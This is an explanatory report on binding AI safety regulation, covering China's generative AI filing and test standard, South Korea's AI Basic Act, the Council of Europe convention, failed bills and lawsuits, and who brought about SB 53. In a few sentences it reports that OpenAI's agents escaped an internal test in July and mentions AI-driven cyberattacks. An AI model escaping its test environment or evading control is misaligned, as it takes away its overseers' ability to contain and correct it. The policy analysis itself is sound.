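China has regulated generative AI since 15 August 2023, two years before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began. Opponents of American AI laws sometimes say otherwise, arguing that China has no binding AI rules and so any American rule only helps Chinese competitors. A company must satisfy the Chinese government before it offers a chatbot to the public, but the requirements mostly concern what the chatbot says rather than what a dangerous model could help someone do. South Korea has safety duties for the very largest models but has suspended the fines. The Council of Europe's AI convention is not yet in force.

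### Getting permission to launch in China

Seven Chinese agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures on generative AI. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, according to AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The phrase is vague, but in practice it covers nearly all public chatbots and image generators, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article by Bit Wise based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024.

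Read literally, Article 17 requires little more than registration. It refers to an older rule on recommendation algorithms, which lets a company file up to ten working days *after* its service starts. But regulators created a second, much tougher procedure for generative AI, which Bit Wise describes roughly as follows.

1. The company completes the ordinary algorithm registration, which is largely a formality.
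2. It tests its own model and submits a report, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords, its rules for labelling training data and its user agreement.
3. It gives officials test accounts so that they can question the model before launch.
4. If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, for as many rounds as it takes.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang has written that many companies now only have to register, while Matt Sheehan thinks the process works more like licensing because regulators withhold acceptance until they are satisfied. The interviews support Sheehan, because officials can block a launch until they are satisfied with the model, even though no company formally fails. The lawyers also said that the procedure kept changing and differed between companies, so the details may be out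 of date.

An app that simply calls a model already on file goes through a simpler registration with the local regulator. Both lists have grown quickly.

| Date | Services filed nationally | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | – |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

China added 497 generative AI services to its registry in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 it added in all of 2025. The 2025 totals come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the latest total comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice on completed filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The increase could reflect a growing industry or a lighter review, since the head of the CAC promised in August 2024 to cut companies' compliance costs. The government publishes only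 successful filings, so outsiders can't work out how often it holds a model back.

The Interim Measures don't apply to a company that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. So they wouldn't have covered a Chinese developer running an internal test like the one OpenAI's agents escaped from, although hacking another company would still have been illegal.

### The test behind the filing

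The details of China's rules are in a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is officially only recommended, but its introduction says it supports filing and registration, so a company that ignores it can expect trouble with both. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar status.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. The provider must build three sets of questions and update them at least once a month.

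| Questions | Minimum number | Minimum sample for the test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

With the minimum sample sizes, a model can therefore give up to 100 bad answers out of 1,000 in the general test. It must refuse at least 285 of the 300 questions it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 15 of the 300 it should answer. The questions it should answer include some on China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a model can't pass by refusing every question about China.

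The standard also covers training data. A provider can't use a source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy". It must then filter what it collects and check a sample of 4,000 items by hand, at least 96% of which must pass. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the American research group that translated the standard, doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

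### How much of the test is about politics?

The provider needs at least 50 general questions on each of the eight risks under core socialist values, which makes 400, or a fifth of the smallest permitted set. Subverting state power, harming national security or the national image, and undermining national unity are clearly political in a narrow sense, and these three risks account for at least 150 questions. The group also includes terrorism, pornography and ethnic hatred, which are not political in that sense.

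The real share is probably higher. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal, as excerpted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, reported that companies had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. That is at least ten times the number of refusal questions the 2025 standard requires. The report suggests that officials ask for much more than the written minimum, although it predates the final standard and practice may have changed.

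China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined sample questions that one of the bodies behind the standard helped write. The questions treated human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation as undermining national unity. The project also asked three Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two, from DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.AI), named none and instead praised the government's work for ethnic groups. The standard had not yet taken effect, so it can't be the only cause of those answers, but they show that political control extends to the models themselves.

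The list of 31 risks does not mention biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. An early draft mentioned long-term dangers such as AI deception and biological weapons. A question about making a nerve agent could come under terrorism, but a company could pass without asking such a question.

Adding such questions would not be enough, because the pass mark suits offensive content better than catastrophic risk. If 50 questions in a set of 2,000 concerned one risk, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model could get all 25 wrong and lose only 2.5 percentage points. The test also measures a model's answers rather than its capabilities, so a model that can explain how to make a pathogen but refuses to do so would pass.

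### Who has China punished?

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026), published in September, lists ten recent enforcement cases, two of which concern generative AI. Regulators ordered a company in Sichuan to take an AI chat and image app offline because it had not labelled its output or met the security assessment requirements. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that resold access to several large models without an assessment. The regulator warned the company, ordered it to correct the problem and dealt with the people responsible.

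Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) warns that the CAC may take down public services that haven't filed, especially those with many users or illegal content. It also reports that the founder of the chatbot service Alien Chat faces criminal prosecution over AI-generated pornographic content. Authorities say they removed 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful AI-generated content in a three-month campaign, according to a newspaper article reprinted by Magzter.

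The Interim Measures easily pass the first test for a binding measure, because providers of public services must file with regulators, in practice before launch, and regulators can warn them, order changes or suspend the service. The measures are in force, and regulators have used them. But all the known cases involve missing paperwork, missing labels or forbidden content, and none involves a model with dangerous capabilities.

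### Labels, larger fines and agents

China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, require two kinds of label on AI-generated content. One must be visible to the user. The other goes in the file's metadata and identifies the content as synthetic, names the service provider and gives a reference number. The Sichuan company had added neither, so its case shows that these rules are being enforced too. They make deepfakes easier to trace but do little about catastrophic risk.

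Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 added the first mention of AI to the law. The new article directs the state to support AI research, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. It gives developers no specific duty, so on its own it fails the first test. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the most serious violations to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. The higher fine could matter more to AI companies than the new article, because some penalties under the Interim Measures come from the Cybersecurity Law.

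In May 2026, three Chinese agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes them as the first sign that China treats agents as a separate subject of regulation. According to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), the guidelines aim both to standardise agents and to promote them.

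A notice from the industry ministry on 6 November has more force, because a phone maker needs the ministry's approval to sell in China. *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (周, 2026) reports that the notice covers phones, tablets and wearable devices sold with an agent installed. It calls for risk assessments and stricter testing before these devices can connect to the telecoms network, and for experts to review later online upgrades. The notice deals with permissions, data and users' rights on consumer devices, so it would not cover an agent running in a developer's own data centre.

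Other new rules cover AI companions, chatbots that simulate a person in an ongoing emotional relationship. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists safety assessments, measures against addiction and extra protection for children and elderly users among the requirements. Work assistants and scientific research are exempt, so the rules don't cover most uses that raise concerns about catastrophic risk.

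China is likely to add more rules. A new national plan calls for better assessment and filing of agents, humanlike services and models that run on a user's own device, according to Legal Daily's *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (2026). The plan does not yet compel companies to do anything. In the commentary, the legal scholar Zhao Jingwu warns that an agent can search for vulnerabilities and write phishing emails tirelessly, while defenders still depend on human labour.

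### Is China's approach to safety converging with the West's?

Chinese experts know about catastrophic risks. In September 2025 China's most influential AI standards body published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. The Carnegie Endowment notes that it covers the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The framework is voluntary, as is an AI safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed in December 2024. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw the pledge as evidence of "a surprising consensus" between Chinese and foreign developers on safeguards.

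Alex Colville of the China Media Project replied that the word for "safety" has a different meaning in China, where it refers first to the party's political security. He pointed out that ten of the 17 companies had also contributed to the 2025 standard.

Singer and Colville can both be right, because Singer's evidence is mostly about what Chinese experts and companies say they worry about, and Colville's is about what the state enforces. Colville has the better evidence on enforcement. China's voluntary documents discuss weapons and loss of control, but its binding test doesn't require any questions about either.

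China therefore has binding AI rules, although it lacks a single comprehensive AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls this a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators write a separate rule for each technology or problem. Chinese developers face a stricter check before launch than American or European ones, since neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act makes a company wait for an official's approval. But the filing system is not proof that China regulates catastrophic risk. China doesn't even have an equivalent of SB 53's duty to publish a safety plan.

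The filing system could still become important for safety. The CAC already sees models before launch and can hold them back, so China could add tests of whether models can help with weapons or hacking without building a new regulator. But the CAC would need different experts and the power to test models that companies use only internally.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's law and the decree that sets out its details took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Much of the act covers "high-impact" uses, such as medical care, and telling users when they are dealing with AI. It also sets separate safety duties for the most powerful models.

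South Korea's safety duties begin at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, the same figure as in California and New York. The model must also use the most advanced technology and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. Its developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

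Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that officials presented these duties as a world first. South Korea may be the first single country to impose them, but the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had already applied for more than five months.

When the act took effect, the Korean government believed that no model in the world met its criteria, although outside estimates from the previous autumn already put a few models above 10^26 FLOP. The act's extra conditions may have excluded those models, or officials may have lacked the figures, since leading developers rarely publish their training compute. The government's belief is even harder to defend in late 2026, because Anthropic has published a safety framework under SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. But no model is publicly known to have come under the Korean duties.

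The maximum fine under South Korea's AI Basic Act is 30 million won (Park, 2026), or about $20,000. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in about half a minute. The grounds for a fine include failing to appoint a representative in South Korea, refusing an inspection and disobeying an order to correct a violation (Cooley, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026). A developer that skipped its risk assessment would therefore risk a fine only if it then ignored an order to do one.

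That fine is suspended for now. In December 2025 the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised to hold off on fines (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). The grace period lasts at least a year and also covers fact-finding investigations (Yoo, 2026, *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*). So until at least 22 January 2027, a developer that ignores the act is breaking the law but will probably face neither an investigation nor a fine.

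IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar no bite* quotes the ministry as wanting an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". It argues that the decree neutralised the law by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach. The ministry could argue that companies needed time to learn a new law, and it has set up a support desk to help them. The EU also gave model providers a year without fines, but its maximum fines are far higher than South Korea's. A large developer has little reason to fear South Korea's fines, even after the grace period ends.

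As written, the act passes the first test because it has named duties, an enforcer and a penalty. It counts as weakened because the ministry postponed the penalties the legislature had enacted.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. It adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty meant to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

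The convention places duties on governments, not directly on companies. A country that joins must ensure that people whose rights an AI system has seriously affected can complain and get a remedy. It must have measures to identify, assess and reduce AI's risks to human rights and democracy, and it must consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. It must also have an independent body to oversee compliance. Systems for national defence are exempt, and countries don't have to apply the convention to work that protects their national security.

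Governments can also choose whether to apply the treaty's main obligations to private companies or address the same risks by other means. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces three responses. Norway chose to apply the obligations, and Ukraine chose other means. The EU will apply the obligations through the AI Act, so its joining the treaty may change very little for companies selling AI in Europe.

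The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the fifth ratification came on 10 January 2027, for example, the wait would end on 10 April and the convention would enter into force on 1 May.

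In October 2026 the Dutch database listed 21 signatories to the Council of Europe's AI convention but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The convention still needed four more ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, because the EU isn't a member. Even if all four had arrived in November, the convention could not have taken effect before March 2027. The United States signed in September 2024 under President Biden, but a signature alone doesn't bind it to carry out the treaty, and ratification would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

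The convention is closest to "enacted but not yet in force", except that it has no start date. It would fail part of the first test even after it took effect. Governments would report on their progress to a conference of the countries that have joined, which couldn't fine a government that did nothing. The convention also has no provisions specific to frontier models, so a country could comply fully without requiring a developer to test one.

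## How many attempts failed, and who brought about the successes?

Outside China, three measures in force in December 2026 put safety duties directly on the developers of the most capable models: the EU's general-purpose chapter, California's SB 53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act. At least 18 other attempts have failed, stalled or not yet started. AI safety advocates deserve most of the credit for SB 53, but much less for the EU chapter, the chip controls or the defeat of the 2025 moratorium.

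### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, developers would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure they could shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage. It would also have required them to get a yearly outside audit and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

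If a violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that took $200 million of computing, the maximum would have been $20 million the first time and $60 million after that, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law based on a model's size and cost could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous, and so give the public a false sense of security. That is a fair criticism of compute thresholds, but it can't fully explain the veto, because SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later, uses the same 10^26 threshold. The bills differ more in the duties they impose, as SB 53 has no release ban, audits or shutdown requirement. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all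 opposed SB 1047, as had Nancy Pelosi, one of the most powerful Democrats in the state. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote, but it hasn't overridden any governor in more than 40 years.

### Two European plans that stalled

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people sue over harm from AI. It would have let courts order companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems. If a company had breached a relevant duty, a court could also have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output unless the company proved otherwise. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between governments and Parliament. A new product liability law that covers software will do part of what the directive was meant to do, and EU countries must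 apply it from 9 December 2026.

In Britain, Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation" for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In November 2024, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. That would have ended UK AISI's dependence on developers' consent. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in step with the Trump administration. The bill had still not become law by December 2026.

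### Bills blocked or waiting in Congress

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has tried twice in 2026. His Secure A.I. Development Act would make developers give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release and fine those that don't comply at least $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The July text from the U.S. Senate (2026) defines a frontier model by its performance on dangerous tasks rather than by training compute.

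His second bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have to put safety plans in place and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would have 30 days to report an incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security. On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Cruz thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and that he wanted it to include a role for "independent judges" and address the patchwork of state laws. AI executives signed the voluntary accord at the White House that same day.

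Two weeks earlier, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had tried the same shortcut for his AI Emergency Button Act. The bill would require any advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch controlled by the company, not the government. Senator Rand Paul objected that such a broad mandate could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for "drug prescription analysis". Paul offered a committee to study superintelligence instead, which Kennedy refused as another delay, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

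Neither objection shows that a majority opposed the bill, because the Senate never held a vote. But a sponsor with enough votes and a supportive committee chair wouldn't usually need unanimous consent. Warner said he would keep pushing his bill after the midterms (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

The House has its own kill-switch bill, from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. According to Lieu's office, it would require the largest developers to be able to contain or shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the government order a shutdown after a serious incident. Tom's Hardware points out that the bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "structured testing", so the escape of OpenAI's agents in July probably wouldn't have triggered the emergency power.

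The most sweeping proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause development of other advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Several current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

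The definition may be the bill's biggest problem. In the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* by Sanders and Casar, the definition covers any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A prosecutor could argue that models already on sale meet it.

Senate negotiators from both parties also worked on a compromise. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes one draft that would have placed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. By the end of September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

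### Lawsuits that ask a court to stop development

Some campaigners have gone to court instead. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI and two other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the complaint relies on documented cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that the technology could destroy humanity.

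The nonprofits sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts order a business to stop unlawful or unfair practices. The practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No defendant had responded by the next day, and no court had ruled.

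This case is hard to win. No statute bans superintelligence, so the plaintiffs must show that building it breaks some other law or is legally unfair. Private plaintiffs must also show that the practice caused them to lose money or property. California's Supreme Court made that easier for nonprofits in 2023, when it ruled that staff time spent responding to a threat can count as such a loss. Even so, a judge would be deciding the future of an industry under a law usually applied to matters such as misleading advertising.

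In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff in Hawaii describes claims of negligent design and public nuisance and seeks a narrower order, a pause only until OpenAI adopts adequate safety measures. A court could supervise such an order more easily because it would apply to one company and end when that company met the conditions.

### What share of attempts succeeded?

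The answer depends mostly on what counts as an attempt. The table starts with measures on frontier developers that a legislature passed or a government put into effect, then adds weaker kinds of attempt.

| What counts as an attempt | Attempts | In force | Share in force | Share in force or enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures passed or put into effect | 7 | 3 | 43% | 71% |
| Also proposals that have definitely died | 10 | 3 | 30% | 50% |
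| Also unfinished bills and the UK's promise | 21 | 3 | 14% | 24% |
| Also chip controls and other hardware measures | 31 | 6 | 19% | 29% |

The first row consists of SB 1047, the revoked reporting duty in Executive Order 14110, the New York and Illinois laws (both counted as enacted), and the three measures in force.

The second row adds the AI Liability Directive, Utah's HB 286 and a 2024 U.S. Senate bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*. The Senate bill, which expired with the last Congress, would have created the office in the Commerce Department.

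The third row adds the UK's promised law, the bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and eight bills in the current Congress. Five are the Warner, Kennedy, Lieu and Sanders bills described above. The other three are a bill by Senator Josh Hawley, the FRONTIER Act, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which would make some developers report to the Commerce secretary.

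The last row adds ten hardware measures. Three are in force: the October 2023 chip rule, the memory control and the November 2026 rule on rented chips. The others are the AI Diffusion Rule, the affiliates rule (suspended until January 2027, so counted as enacted), the GAIN AI Act, three chip bills before Congress, and a bill to halt new data centres. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced the data centre bill in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

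Different counting choices would change these figures. China's Interim Measures are binding, but the test behind them doesn't cover weapons or loss of control. Including them would raise the first row to four out of eight. Counting SB 1047 and SB 53 as one campaign, and Warner's two bills as another, would raise the third row from 14% to 16%. The list probably misses state bills that died with little press coverage, so the true share in the third row is likely lower.

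A low share is normal for legislation. Only about 2% of bills introduced in recent Congresses became law. If each of the nine federal bills in the count had that chance, the probability that none would pass is:

0.98^9 ≈ 83%

So the federal failures are very weak evidence about AI in particular. Comparing federal and state results is more useful. None of the nine federal bills has become law, while three of the seven state bills have.

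### Who got SB 53 passed?

SB 53 has the clearest record of who was behind it. California lets outside organisations "sponsor" a bill, which usually means they helped write it and lobbied for it. SB 53 had three sponsors: Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, which both work on AI safety, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on corporate power and inequality. Encode AI and Economic Security California Action had also sponsored SB 1047, together with the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety.

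The veto of SB 1047 led directly to SB 53. Newsom asked a group of academics to recommend a better approach, and their June 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. In July Wiener expanded SB 53 to include those ideas. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, three weeks before Newsom signed it.

California would probably not have had a frontier law in 2025 without the safety groups. They sponsored the earlier bill that failed, and no other organised interest was asking for rules on catastrophic risk. Safety advocates also campaigned for New York's RAISE Act, so it isn't evidence that such laws pass without them. But the advocates didn't get what they first asked for in California, where the governor and the companies had more influence over how little the law requires.

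### The EU chapter

The Commission's original AI Act proposal, from April 2021, had no chapter on general-purpose models. That summer, the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risk, urged the EU to cover them. Companies lobbied against this. In 2022, OpenAI told officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents that TIME obtained.

Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which made it hard to defend an AI law that ignored the world's best-known AI product. Researchers more concerned with discrimination and corporate power than with extinction also wanted these models covered. The AI Now Institute, for example, published a joint statement to that effect in April 2023. Late that year, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties with codes of conduct, but Parliament's negotiators resisted.

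Even without AI safety groups, the EU would therefore probably have adopted some rules for general-purpose models. If safety advocates made a difference in Brussels, it was most likely to the duties on systemic risk. Rules on documentation and copyright had many supporters, but far fewer people were asking for tests of whether a model could help build a weapon or escape control.

### Chip controls and the moratorium

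The case for crediting safety advocates with the chip controls depends more on who joined the government than on lobbying. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work, gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose researchers studied how chip exports could give the United States leverage over China. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, and his CSET colleagues Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan joined the Biden White House in 2021. The administration issued the first controls in October 2022.

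But the first Trump administration had cut Huawei off from foreign-made chips in 2020 and pressed the Netherlands not to sell China the most advanced chipmaking machines. A national commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, recommended tighter controls on such machines in March 2021, so some restrictions were very likely coming anyway. The CSET alumni may have mattered more for the decision to control AI chips specifically, but no public record shows who persuaded whom.

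Republican governors, child-safety groups and musicians influenced the deciding votes on the moratorium more than AI safety groups did, though AI safety groups helped organise the coalition.

Lobbying disclosures list sums and subjects, but not what a lobbyist asked for or whether it worked. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Meta reported about $24 million. The disclosures show that the safety groups were heavily outspent, which makes SB 53 a more impressive result and the losses in Congress less surprising.

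### Does the effort belong in technical research instead?

A sceptic would say that governance work has produced little that binds anyone. Only three of 21 attempts are in force, and no authority is publicly known to have fined a developer under any of them. SB 53 lets companies set their own safety commitments, South Korea has suspended its fines, and President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 with one signature. Congress didn't act even when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI asked for a slowdown in September 2026. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Warner said (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

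Technical work can help even if legislation fails, though this isn't an argument against legislation. In *Ten People on the Inside* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research imagines a developer that mostly ignores the danger but employs about ten people who take it seriously. They can't make the company do anything burdensome, so research that makes safeguards easy to adopt could matter a great deal.

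In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Effective Altruism Forum, 2023), Nora Belrose argued more strongly that a pause would slow alignment research too, because researchers learn by working with capable models. That is a serious objection to the Sanders bill and the San Francisco lawsuit. It doesn't apply to the three measures in force, since none of them pauses development across the industry.

Supporters of governance work reply that binding rules came quickly. The EU's general-purpose duties began to apply two years and eight months after ChatGPT's release, and SB 53 followed five months later. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, argued on LessWrong in 2025 that the field employed far too many researchers and too few advocates. If he was right, the poor results partly reflect how little funding advocacy received. The count supports him only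 in part, because his own group concentrated on Congress, where nothing has passed, while a few organisations in California got a law passed within two years of starting.

The other reply is that somebody has to be obliged to use what researchers discover. Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that self-regulation was a good first step but that governments would have to make sure companies complied. The Hugging Face breach supports this view, because the United Nations' scientific panel blamed it first on neglect of basic cybersecurity, so OpenAI already had access to the knowledge it needed. But the breach also supports the sceptic, because SB 53 and the EU's duties were already in force and neither prevented it. The EU couldn't yet impose fines, and SB 53 sets no standard for test security.

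The two kinds of work also overlap. Better ways to measure risk would make a release ban like the one New York dropped easier to pass and enforce. In the EU, they could have a legal effect without another vote, because Article 55 requires "state-of-the-art" evaluations. If researchers develop a much better test for whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, a provider there may have to use it. In California, a developer would have to use it only if its own framework required it.
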